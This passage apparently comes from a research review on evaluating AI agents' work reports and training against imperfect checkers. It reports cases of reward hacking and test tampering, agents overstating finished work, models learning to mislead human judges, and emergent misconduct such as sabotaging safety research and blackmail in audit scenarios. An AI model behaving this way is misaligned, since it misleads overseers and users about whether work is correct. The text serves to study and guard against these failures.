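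Suppose two detectors each miss 13% of unfaithful claims. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same claim 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss it 13% of the time, and the second detector adds nothing. Real checkers fall in between. With a correlation of 0.39 between their mistakes, both would miss about 6%.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

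*k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*],

where *k* is the number of judges and *c* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. On two other sets of questions, the best member was right more often than the panel.

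Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The effect could also be larger or smaller for code or work reports. But two studies of other judge panels also found that the judges were worth far fewer independent votes than their number. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51. A panel can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* did better than any of its members, but agreement among judges is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

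Choosing models from different developers may help, but the evidence is mixed. In SynthAVE, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that differences in family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

The concern applies especially to OpenAI's code reviewer, which uses the same underlying model as the agent that writes the code. Trębacz and colleagues found that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 53% on human-written ones. The reviewer also found a larger share of known faults in human-written code. Shared blind spots could explain both results, but so could differences in the pull requests or in how authors respond. The team concludes that the reviewer remains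 similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

Adding a checker also adds false alarms. If a team uses two independent detectors with FaithDetector's error rates and acts when either one raises an alarm, recall rises from 87% to 98%, but the false-alarm rate doubles to 4.4%. If 2% of claims are bad, precision falls from 44% to 31%. A check that uses different evidence is usually a better addition than another check of the same text. For example, a hidden test runs the code and doesn't use the report, so a persuasive report can't affect the result.

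### Checking a repair with a cited report

These results suggest the following evaluation for an agent that delivers a patch, a work report and citations.

1. Save the task, the code before and after the change, the complete log, the report and a copy of each cited page as the agent saw it.
2. Run hidden tests for the reported fault, and regression tests, which check that everything that used to work still does. The people or programs doing this shouldn't see the report.
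3. Split the report into claims and compare each one with the log. Mark it supported, unfaithful or undecided.
4. Open the cited sources and judge whether each supports its claim.
5. Send people every case where the checks disagree or can't reach a verdict, along with a random sample of the cases that passed everything.
6. Score the work and the report separately, with the citations on a line of their own.

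The fifth step includes a random sample because checkers can miss the same errors. If people review only disputed cases, they never see the ones that every checker wrongly accepted.

The page-count patch fails the hidden test with 9 items, the report on it makes two unfaithful claims, and the citation doesn't support the claim about rounding. From these three results, a maintainer knows that the code needs another repair, the tests still have to be written, and the agent's explanation of `//` can't be reused in the documentation.

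For the third step, Yang and colleagues suggest questions that match their four categories of unfaithful claim. Cases from their study show what each question can uncover.

| Question | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Which required outcome has the agent established? | All changes for a drop-down list were in place | It had changed one form, but the page's separate controls still used text boxes |
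| What does the record actually show? | Pending to-do items had risen from 6 to 14 | The folder contained 10 |
| Does the evidence belong to this version? | The service was "deployed and healthy" after a repair | The health check was for an older version |
| What supports this explanation? | A particular audio function produced silence | No test had isolated that function as the cause |

They advise spending the most effort on claims that people will use to decide what to merge, deploy or build on. The wrong to-do count was a nuisance, but a team that believed the claim about the service might have left a known fault unfixed.

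An agent can make checking easier by writing claims that someone can verify. Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent says that work is finished or that something works, it should state which version it means, the conditions under which it checked, the record that supports the claim and what remains unverified. For the page-count patch, the agent could write: "In the current version, the existing test with 10 items at three per page passes (last command in the log). I tried no other input and added no tests."

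There is evidence for the separate checks, but the studies did not test this whole sequence, so nobody knows how many bad repairs it would stop or whether it would be worth the time. Yang and colleagues present their questions and reporting format as proposals, and say that the effect on readers' decisions is untested. FaithDetector has been evaluated only once, by its developers, on reports from public projects, so its performance on a company's private code is unknown.

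### Three reports of the same work

Separate scores for the work and the report are useful only if the evaluator can judge one without being swayed by the other. Yang and colleagues propose testing this by keeping the work and its log fixed and changing only the report, so that one version overstates the work, one describes it accurately and one hedges too much. For the page-count patch, the three versions could look like this.

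| Report | Text | Score for the work | Score for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated | "Fixed for all inputs, tests added." | Fail | Low |
| Faithful | "The test with 10 items passes. I tried no other input and added no tests." | Fail | High |
| Over-hedged | "I changed a line, but I can't say whether anything works." | Fail | Low |

The code is the same in all three rows, so its score should be the same too. If an evaluator scores the repair higher in the overstated version, its judgment of the code depends partly on the agent's prose. The test would also detect the weakness that Greenblatt and Advani found in AI reviewers.

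The over-hedged version is included because an agent can avoid every false claim by reporting almost nothing. In one SWE-chat case, an agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places, but in one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting import. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the work the agent had completed. A faithful correction would list the places the agent had updated and say that the button still needed its tooltip.

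Yang and colleagues do not specify how to calculate the report's score. It could count both the false claims in the report and the important facts in the log that the report leaves out. The overstated report would do badly on both measures. The over-hedged one makes no false claims, but it leaves out that the visible test passed and that the agent added no tests. Somebody would still have to decide which facts are important. The three-report test is also still a proposal.

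### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a person checks 60 randomly chosen reports that passed every automatic check and finds nothing wrong. If the true error rate among such reports is *q*, the chance of drawing 60 good ones in a row is (1 − *q*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 4.9%. The result therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%, but it doesn't rule out a rate of 3% or 4%, which would mean 30 or 40 bad reports in every 1,000 accepted.

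Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates the limit: 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. The team would need 299 checks without an error to bring the limit down to 1%. One error in the 60 checks would raise the limit from 4.9% to about 7.7%.

The calculation also assumes that the person notices every error. If reviewers catch only 87% of errors, finding none in 60 checks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.6%. The cases must also be a random sample of everything that passed. Disputed cases are more likely to be bad, so adding them to the sample would make the estimate too high, while checking only short or easy reports would probably make it too low.

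Checking 60 claims from a few reports also gives weaker evidence than checking one claim from each of 60 reports, because errors tend to cluster in certain reports. In the SWE-chat sample, a small share of the reports contained most of the unfaithful claims. A team that checked claims from only a few good reports could find no errors and miss many in the others.

In the validation by Hirsch and colleagues, people needed about 10 minutes to trace and classify one sentence from a research report. At that pace, 60 checks take about 10 hours and 299 take about 50 hours, not counting the time for a second reader to check the same cases.

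## Training experiments that reward checked work

When a model is trained with a checker's verdict as the reward, it learns whatever earns a better verdict, which may not be better work. A training experiment therefore also needs a measure of quality that isn't part of the reward. If the reward goes up and that measure doesn't, the model has learned to satisfy the checker without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

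### Persuading people who have three minutes

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch.

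In one task, the model Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choices. The researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies.

In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest. The researchers picked this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests.

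Live judges took part only after the training, when 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
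|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Less effort by the judges doesn't explain this, at least for the programs, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output.

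After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. In one case, its program passed the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The earlier model's program did not pass the judge's tests, though it passed 58.3% of the full suite.

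As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models got better at the task, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The same experiment with the missing text restored

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. They found that the code for the question-answering task cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

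A model in that position can't learn to be correct. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with the full passage available to both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original study it had stayed around 50%. (An appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, which is larger still.)

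To see how much of this came from the missing text, they removed the passages again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full text clearly mattered for learning. But reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, didn't return. This weakens their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original hacking, because the newer model or the new prompting was enough to remove it. Their definition is also narrow, since it excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays flat, which is the pattern Wen's team was worried about.

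The original researchers replied that the limits were deliberate, since people judging long documents in a hurry also can't check everything. That is true of many human judges, but the paper hadn't mentioned these limits and had presented its training as standard practice. The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

The programming result looks more reliable. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were intact, though the experiment's code cut the rest short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The reward was also realistic, since developers often have only a few easy tests. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that training on weak tests can produce programs that fool a reviewer who uses similar tests, but it is poor evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

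### Ratings given after the outcome

Wen's judges had to predict whether an answer would turn out to be right. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried letting the judge see the outcome before evaluating the answer.

The main setting is an online shop where the chatbot knows the features of three products and the customer has to ask about them. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while one trained with hindsight truthfully said that none did.

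With immediate feedback, a simulated customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends. With hindsight feedback, the customer first decides what to buy, then learns from a world model (a model that predicts what happens next) whether the product meets the requirement, and only then rates the chatbot. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model, so no real people supplied ratings for training.

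In simplified notation, an immediate rating reflects

E[*U* | *b*],

the utility *U* that customers expect given *b*, their beliefs after the conversation. A chatbot can raise this by making the beliefs rosier. A hindsight rating reflects

E[*U* | *w*],

where *w* is the world model's information. If the world model never sees the conversation, exaggeration can't change its prediction of how a given purchase will turn out. The chatbot can still affect the rating by influencing what the customer buys, but now it gains by steering the customer to a product that works.

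The researchers also calculated a true utility from the products' actual features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying one that meets it scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. If the customer needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 for one when the cheapest costs $800, the score is 0.8.

In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true utility below zero. Hindsight training raised both. The team then had 200 people use chatbots based on Llama-3-8B across ten shopping scenarios.

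| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the first row, people's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were about equal, but on average the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing. The improvement from hindsight training also carried over to other tests. On a benchmark of invented facts, the average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and fell to 0.43 with immediate feedback.

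The simulation leaves out much of what makes real consequences hard to use. The customer learns at once whether the television has 8K resolution, and the answer is a plain yes or no. A faulty software repair may do no visible harm for months, and by then many other changes could be the cause. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

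In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing further, so anyone the chatbot wrongly talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower the rating. Participants also chose between products to meet requirements the researchers had set, and the chatbot's replies were pre-written. There is good evidence that delayed ratings can remove an incentive to exaggerate when the outcome is quick and clear, but much less evidence about rewarding work whose faults appear late.

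### Training on tests that code can exploit

For code, a test suite can supply the outcome immediately, provided that passing the tests means the program works. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and working as required. Its visible tests check each required feature separately, while its held-out tests combine those features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed almost all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out tests, especially for smaller models.

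In the most extreme case, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table. Other gaps were less blatant and may not have been deliberate, such as features that worked alone but not together. *SpecBench* evaluates finished models and doesn't train any, but a developer who used the visible tests as a reward couldn't tell these agents apart, because nearly all of them would get full marks.

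*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies the paired scoring from the spam-filter test to training. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters practise on 1,461 programming problems. Their reward comes from a leaky evaluator, which a program can trick, along with a small requirement about the format of the answer. A strict evaluator scores the same programs, but its scores don't affect training. If 90% of programs passed the leaky evaluator and 40% passed the strict one, at least half of all the programs would have been rewarded despite failing the strict one.

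*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a model two files, one where it must write an arithmetic expression and another containing the test that judges it. The model can solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. The researchers tried adding a sentence to the training prompt that said, in effect, that the test would pass perfectly if the model did this without errors. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited the loophole almost every time. They almost never did so in the final evaluation, when the researchers removed the sentence.

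This technique is called inoculation prompting. In theory, if the training prompt asks for or excuses the bad behaviour, the model learns to associate the behaviour with that prompt and not with its work in general. The *Countdown-Code* result fits this idea, though a low rate of tampering doesn't by itself show that the models solved more puzzles honestly. The result also doesn't show how the models behave when a user's request resembles the training sentence.

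Teaching a model good principles beforehand seems less effective against this kind of reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) took versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b that had been through character training, which aims to give a model stable values or rules of conduct, and trained them on coding tasks with exploitable tests. The models still learned to cheat, as measured on held-out tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, which only a cheating solution can pass.

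### When cheating on tests spreads

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also change in ways that have nothing to do with code. Researchers first saw this in models they had trained to write insecure programs without disclosing the flaws. The models began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning went on to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Of the mitigations the team tested, inoculation prompting most reliably prevented this wider misconduct, although the models still cheated on the tests.

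In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could earn the reward, for example, by ending the program before any test ran or by checking for the test inputs and returning the expected answers. Hints in the prompt described these tricks, so the experiment shows what may follow once a model learns to cheat, but not how often a model would discover the tricks unaided.

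The measure of misconduct was independent of the coding reward. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, held a range of conversations with each trained model, and a judge scored them on eight kinds of bad behaviour. In one further scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could fabricate a legal violation by a colleague so that the company would expand the model's role. The overall score is the average of all ten results, and a higher score is worse.

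| Training | Learned to cheat on tests | Misconduct score |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Yes | 0.25–0.36 |
| Exploitable tests with an inoculation prompt | Yes | Close to that of models that never cheated |
| Same tasks with the loopholes closed | No | Lower than after ordinary cheating |
| Documents approving of cheating, then exploitable tests | Yes | 0.37–0.55 |

Closing the loopholes is the direct solution because it stops both the cheating and the misconduct that came with it. But a developer has to know where the loopholes are, and the audits of SWE-bench suggest that even heavily used tests contain many faults. The experiment also didn't measure whether models trained on the patched tasks wrote better programs.

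Inoculation helps when a loophole has gone unnoticed. One of the prompts included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". This changed what the model learned from cheating, but the model still cheated, so users would still need to test its code. The evidence for the method is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), which found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models tested.

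The last row of the table comes from an attempt to inoculate the model before training began. The researchers first trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents they had written, which described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weak tests. The model accepted this view by every direct measure. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating when asked to judge it. But it then learned to cheat faster than before and ended up with worse misconduct scores. The two sets of scores, from four runs and five, did not overlap (p = 0.008).

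Their explanation is that the documents had to break a link the model had already learned between cheating and being a bad actor, and may have strengthened it instead. In a comparison, documents that created a new link between reward hacking and particular ethical views did have the intended effect. The model gave the desired answers about cheating, but those answers did not predict how it would behave after the next round of training, so asking a model for its opinions may not be a reliable way to check it.

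Developers can also train the checker. Trębacz and colleagues found that training OpenAI's reviewer specifically for code review made it less likely to leave wrong or unimportant comments. They give no controlled comparison of coding agents trained with and without this reviewer, so the result applies only to the reviewer itself.

### Rewarding evidence for an answer

Rewards for citations raise a similar problem, because a model can improve the match between its text and its sources without getting closer to the truth. DeepMind's GopherCite, an early attempt from 2022, learned from people's preferences to back its answers with word-for-word quotations from web pages. Its developers cautioned that evidence can support a false claim, and that citation could be only one part of making a model trustworthy.

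In Wen's question-answering experiment, the reward didn't depend on the source. The models invented evidence both before and after training, but people found the inventions more convincing after training. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model quoted made-up economic statistics, and the judge accepted the wrong answer partly because of them.

The model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. These are harder for a checker to catch because a search for the quoted words succeeds. The reader has to look at the surrounding text to see that the passage as a whole supports a different answer.

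In the corrected version of the experiment, a program checked each quotation against the story and marked exact matches "verified" and everything else "unverified". The reward model could see the story and had instructions to distrust unverified quotations and to give high scores only when both the argument and the answer were correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in this run, so the model's answers became correct more often and did not just look better supported.

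Chandna and colleagues did not test the quotation marks separately, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Accuracy stayed near chance without the full story, so a reward model's access to the source probably matters more than a program that matches strings. But the researchers also restored the story for the model that answered the questions, which could hardly have improved without it.

The task was also unusually favourable because the story determined the right answer to each question, so an answer well supported by the text was nearly always true. Sources on the open web can be wrong, so a reward for citation support could give full marks to a research agent's false claim if the cited source contains the same error. To find out whether training had made such an agent's claims more accurate, an evaluator would need answers established independently of the cited pages.

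### Rewarding an honest report

An agent that cuts corners often has the facts needed for an honest report. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, mentioned incomplete work far more often in its reasoning than in what it told the user. Rewarding disclosure could therefore lead the model to report information it already has.

A model can lose its reward for a task by admitting a shortcoming in its work. Suppose an agent submits `n // k + 1` for the page-count function, and the grader approves it. If the agent adds that it tried only one input, the grader may recheck the code and withdraw the approval. Training on that single score would teach the agent to leave out such admissions.

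In OpenAI's confession training, published by Joglekar and colleagues in December 2025, the model first gives its main answer and then writes a second output, called a confession. The reward for the confession's honesty does not depend on how well the model did the task. For the page-count patch, the agent could earn the task reward for its code and another reward for confessing that its claim "fixed for all inputs" had no basis.

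According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), which reviews the method, the trained models had low false-negative rates, meaning they seldom misbehaved without confessing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they confess to faults that aren't there.

A model can confess only what it has noticed, so an agent that misreads a test log may honestly repeat the mistake in its confession. An honest confession also doesn't correct the original report, so a user who reads only that report would still believe that the patch worked for all inputs. The developer has to show the confession to the user, or use it to decide which reports a person should check.

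Some related work suggests that learning to admit mistakes in one setting can carry over to others, much as learning to cheat does. In self-report fine-tuning, researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then became more willing to reveal hidden harmful goals under adversarial questioning, which the training had not covered. Researchers on a separate project at Anthropic found that training models to be more honest in ordinary chat can also improve their reports about themselves.

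*Split Personality Training* raises the further concern that training a model to confess could in theory make it worse at its tasks, because the training changes the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for its normal work. The paper instead proposes training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, to report honestly. The developer switches the adapter off while the model works and switches it on to question the model afterwards. Because the adapter is off while the model does the task and writes its ordinary reports, training it cannot affect the work or make those reports more honest.

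### Assurances written for the judge

All of these methods depend on a judge that can distinguish an honest account from a reassuring one. Yang and colleagues describe a judge that failed to do so when scoring Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what a tool would return to an agent. Such a simulator lets developers train agents without running every command. It learned to insert assurances of success, or to repeat the judge's own criteria, in the predicted output. Its scores rose, but its predictions did not become more accurate.

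In the page-count example, an accurate prediction for a test with nine items would show that the patch returns 4 instead of 3. A simulator that has learned this trick might add a line saying that all requirements were met. An agent trained on such output could learn from false reports of success.

An earlier system, SALMON, had a similar problem. The assistant began to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. But in one test with GPT-4 as the judge, a fixed persuasive reply that contained nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons, while replies structured to exploit the judge did far better.

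A judge of work reports could avoid some of this by comparing individual claims with the work record. Yang's team suggests that FaithDetector could provide such feedback at scale, telling the agent what was wrong with each unfaithful claim and which part of the record shows the error. They also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to write false claims that it misses. Training against a monitor that reads a model's reasoning carries a similar risk, because the model may learn to leave the evidence out of its reasoning.

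Yang and colleagues did not run this training, so their study doesn't show whether it would make reports more faithful without slowing the agent's progress on its tasks. They propose comparing agents trained on the same tasks with and without claim-level feedback. Hidden tests could measure progress on the code, but measuring whether the reports have improved requires a check other than the detector that supplies the reward.

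Suppose 20 of every 100 claims are unfaithful before training, and the detector catches 17 of them. After training, it catches only 3 per 100. If people who read the logs then find 4 unfaithful claims in every 100, the agent has become more honest, but if they find 18, it has mostly learned which unfaithful claims the detector misses.

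## Theoretical limits on learning from checks

A developer can use a checker to get better work from a model either by having the model make many attempts and keeping one that passes, or by training it to produce passing attempts more often. The checker's errors limit both methods, but training can still work despite some errors that make selecting a passing attempt almost useless.

### Keeping the answers that pass

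Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers is right, and that the checker accepts right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*pa* ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*].

| Answers right before the check (*p*) | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 20% | 83% |
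| 10% | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 10% | 100% | 20% | 36% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 84% |

This is the earlier calculation for the precision of alarms, applied to approvals. The first two rows use the same checker, but in the second it faces nine wrong answers for every right one. Cutting its false accepts to a tenth helps, but making it accept every right answer hardly changes the result.

Running the same checker repeatedly and taking the majority verdict can help or hurt, because it removes the checker's inconsistency but also makes its usual mistakes more certain. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works through two cases in which 40% of the answers are right. In both, the checker accepts about 47% of the wrong answers on one run. After many runs, the majority verdict accepts 60% of them, because the checker is more likely than not to accept each of those on any run. In the first case, the checker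 always accepts 90% of the right answers and always rejects the rest, so repetition changes only its verdicts on wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, each right answer has a 60% chance of passing any one run, so the majority verdict eventually accepts all of them, and the share rises from 46% to 53%.

### Why more attempts reach a ceiling

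Repeated sampling has a ceiling on accuracy if each attempt at a task has the same chance of being right, the checker accepts some wrong answers, and the process stops at the first answer that passes. More attempts then make it more likely that some answer passes, but the first accepted answer is equally likely to be right whether it came on the second attempt or the two-hundredth.

With the numbers in the table's second row, one attempt has a 27.5% chance of passing. Ten attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one pass, but the accepted answer still has a 35% chance of being right. Users would receive a right answer about 33% of the time and a wrong one about 63% of the time.

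Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker, then used much larger test suites to judge whether the programs that passed were correct. Programs that passed were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so those models couldn't match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

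They also gave each right program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. If the penalty is four times the value of a right program, using an accepted program is worthwhile only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. At that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

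An accepted answer is less likely to be right if many attempts failed before it, because the task is more likely to be hard. On any one task, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as one accepted on the first, but tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On an easy task, where 90% of attempts are right, nearly every accepted answer is right. On a hard task, where 1% of attempts are right, only 32% of accepted answers are. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so an answer that first passes on the twentieth attempt almost certainly belongs to a hard task. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematics, where human experts judged more of the accepted answers wrong when the model had needed more attempts. A team that samples repeatedly should therefore record how many attempts failed before the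 one it kept.

The ceiling disappears if the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, whose false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. But a formal proof shows only that the formal statement is true, and that statement may be a bad translation of the original problem. The ceiling also depends on the model and checker staying fixed. An agent that uses a failed test to revise its work no longer draws from the same distribution of answers, and Stroebl and colleagues didn't test that case.

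### When learning survives a noisy checker

Training can work even when most accepted answers are wrong. A common method favours answers whose reward is above the average for the same question. If right answers earn an average reward of *a* and wrong ones earn *b*, right answers do better on average as long as *a* is greater than *b*. The checker that made selection only 35% reliable accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so training with it would still favour right answers on average.

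Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into an equation for *w*, the share of wrong answers to a question:

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* × (*a* − *b*)/*σ* × *w*²(1 − *w*)².

Here *η* sets the speed of training and *σ* is the spread of the rewards. If *a* exceeds *b*, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero. If they are equal, training doesn't push the share either way, and if *b* is larger, the share grows towards one. As long as *a* exceeds *b*, noise changes how fast the model learns but not the end result. When *a* − *b* is 0.5, the model needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker. The last factor stops learning when every answer is wrong (*w* = 1), because there is no right answer to reinforce.

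Experiments with random errors are broadly consistent with this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and redrew the verifier's errors throughout training. Performance stayed within one percentage point of clean training at up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%.

The result that noise affects only how fast a model learns is weaker in practice, because training budgets are finite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad's models scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *a* − *b* at 0.3, they scored 14.6 when most errors were false accepts and 16.0 when most were false rejects. The survey also notes that many developers penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. With that penalty, the theory predicts that final accuracy depends on the noise, so longer training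 may not close the gap.

A developer who knows both error rates can correct the reward *r* by replacing it with (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). For *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.20, an accepted answer then gets 1.07 and a rejected one −0.27, so the corrected reward averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction becomes unstable when *a* and *b* are close, because it divides by their difference. It also assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, which is rarely true of a test suite.

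### How training changes the errors

The visible test in the page-count example always accepts the wrong patch `n // k + 1`, so its false-accept rate for that answer is 100%. Repeating the test during training doesn't average the error away, because the wrong patch earns the same reward as the correct repair every time.

Suppose that 10 of a model's first 100 answers are right and all 10 pass. Of the 90 wrong answers, 18 always pass and 72 always fail. The average false-accept rate is 20%, so a developer who measured it before training would expect learning to succeed. Training removes the 72 answers that fail, leaving 10 right and 18 wrong answers that earn the same reward. If their proportions don't change, accuracy stops at 36%, the ceiling that selection reaches with the same checker. The false-accept rate rises from 20% to 100%, even though the checker hasn't changed. In Rad and colleagues'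 model, the most common kind of accepted answer eventually crowds out the others, so accuracy could fall to zero if that answer is wrong.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, demonstrated the problem on arithmetic by adding chosen errors to a perfect checker. When the checker also accepted answers that were close but wrong, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and true accuracy stalled. They then halved the accepted range so that it covered only one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-accept rate but made the result worse. The model apparently learned to aim too high or too low.

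They then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and mostly kept doing the arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation program code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the rewarded phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be right, but a false-accept rate averages over both factors.

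False rejects did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. A model can get around such errors only if the checker accepts some form of the right answer. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting a collapse. The experiment used the faults already in MBPP's tests instead of adding artificial ones. One set of models trained on the original tests, about three per task, and another on roughly a hundred extra tests per task. After 400 steps, the models trained on the extra tests were only 0.20 percentage points better on held-out tasks, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The weak tests did reward bad code, and nearly half of the 2,821 suspicious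 passes were wrong programs, but the rate of such passes didn't grow.

Zhang suggests that training reinforced mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. Each weak test also tended to accept different wrong programs, so no single trick like "Certainly" worked everywhere. The result is evidence that faulty tests don't always ruin training. However, the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so it doesn't show what a stronger model would find over a longer run.

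Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two experiments by arguing that an error's overall rate matters less than whether the model can find and reproduce it. That conclusion fits the studies they reviewed, but 44 of the 46 that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. They note that nobody has yet extended the theory of random errors to errors that a model can learn to trigger.
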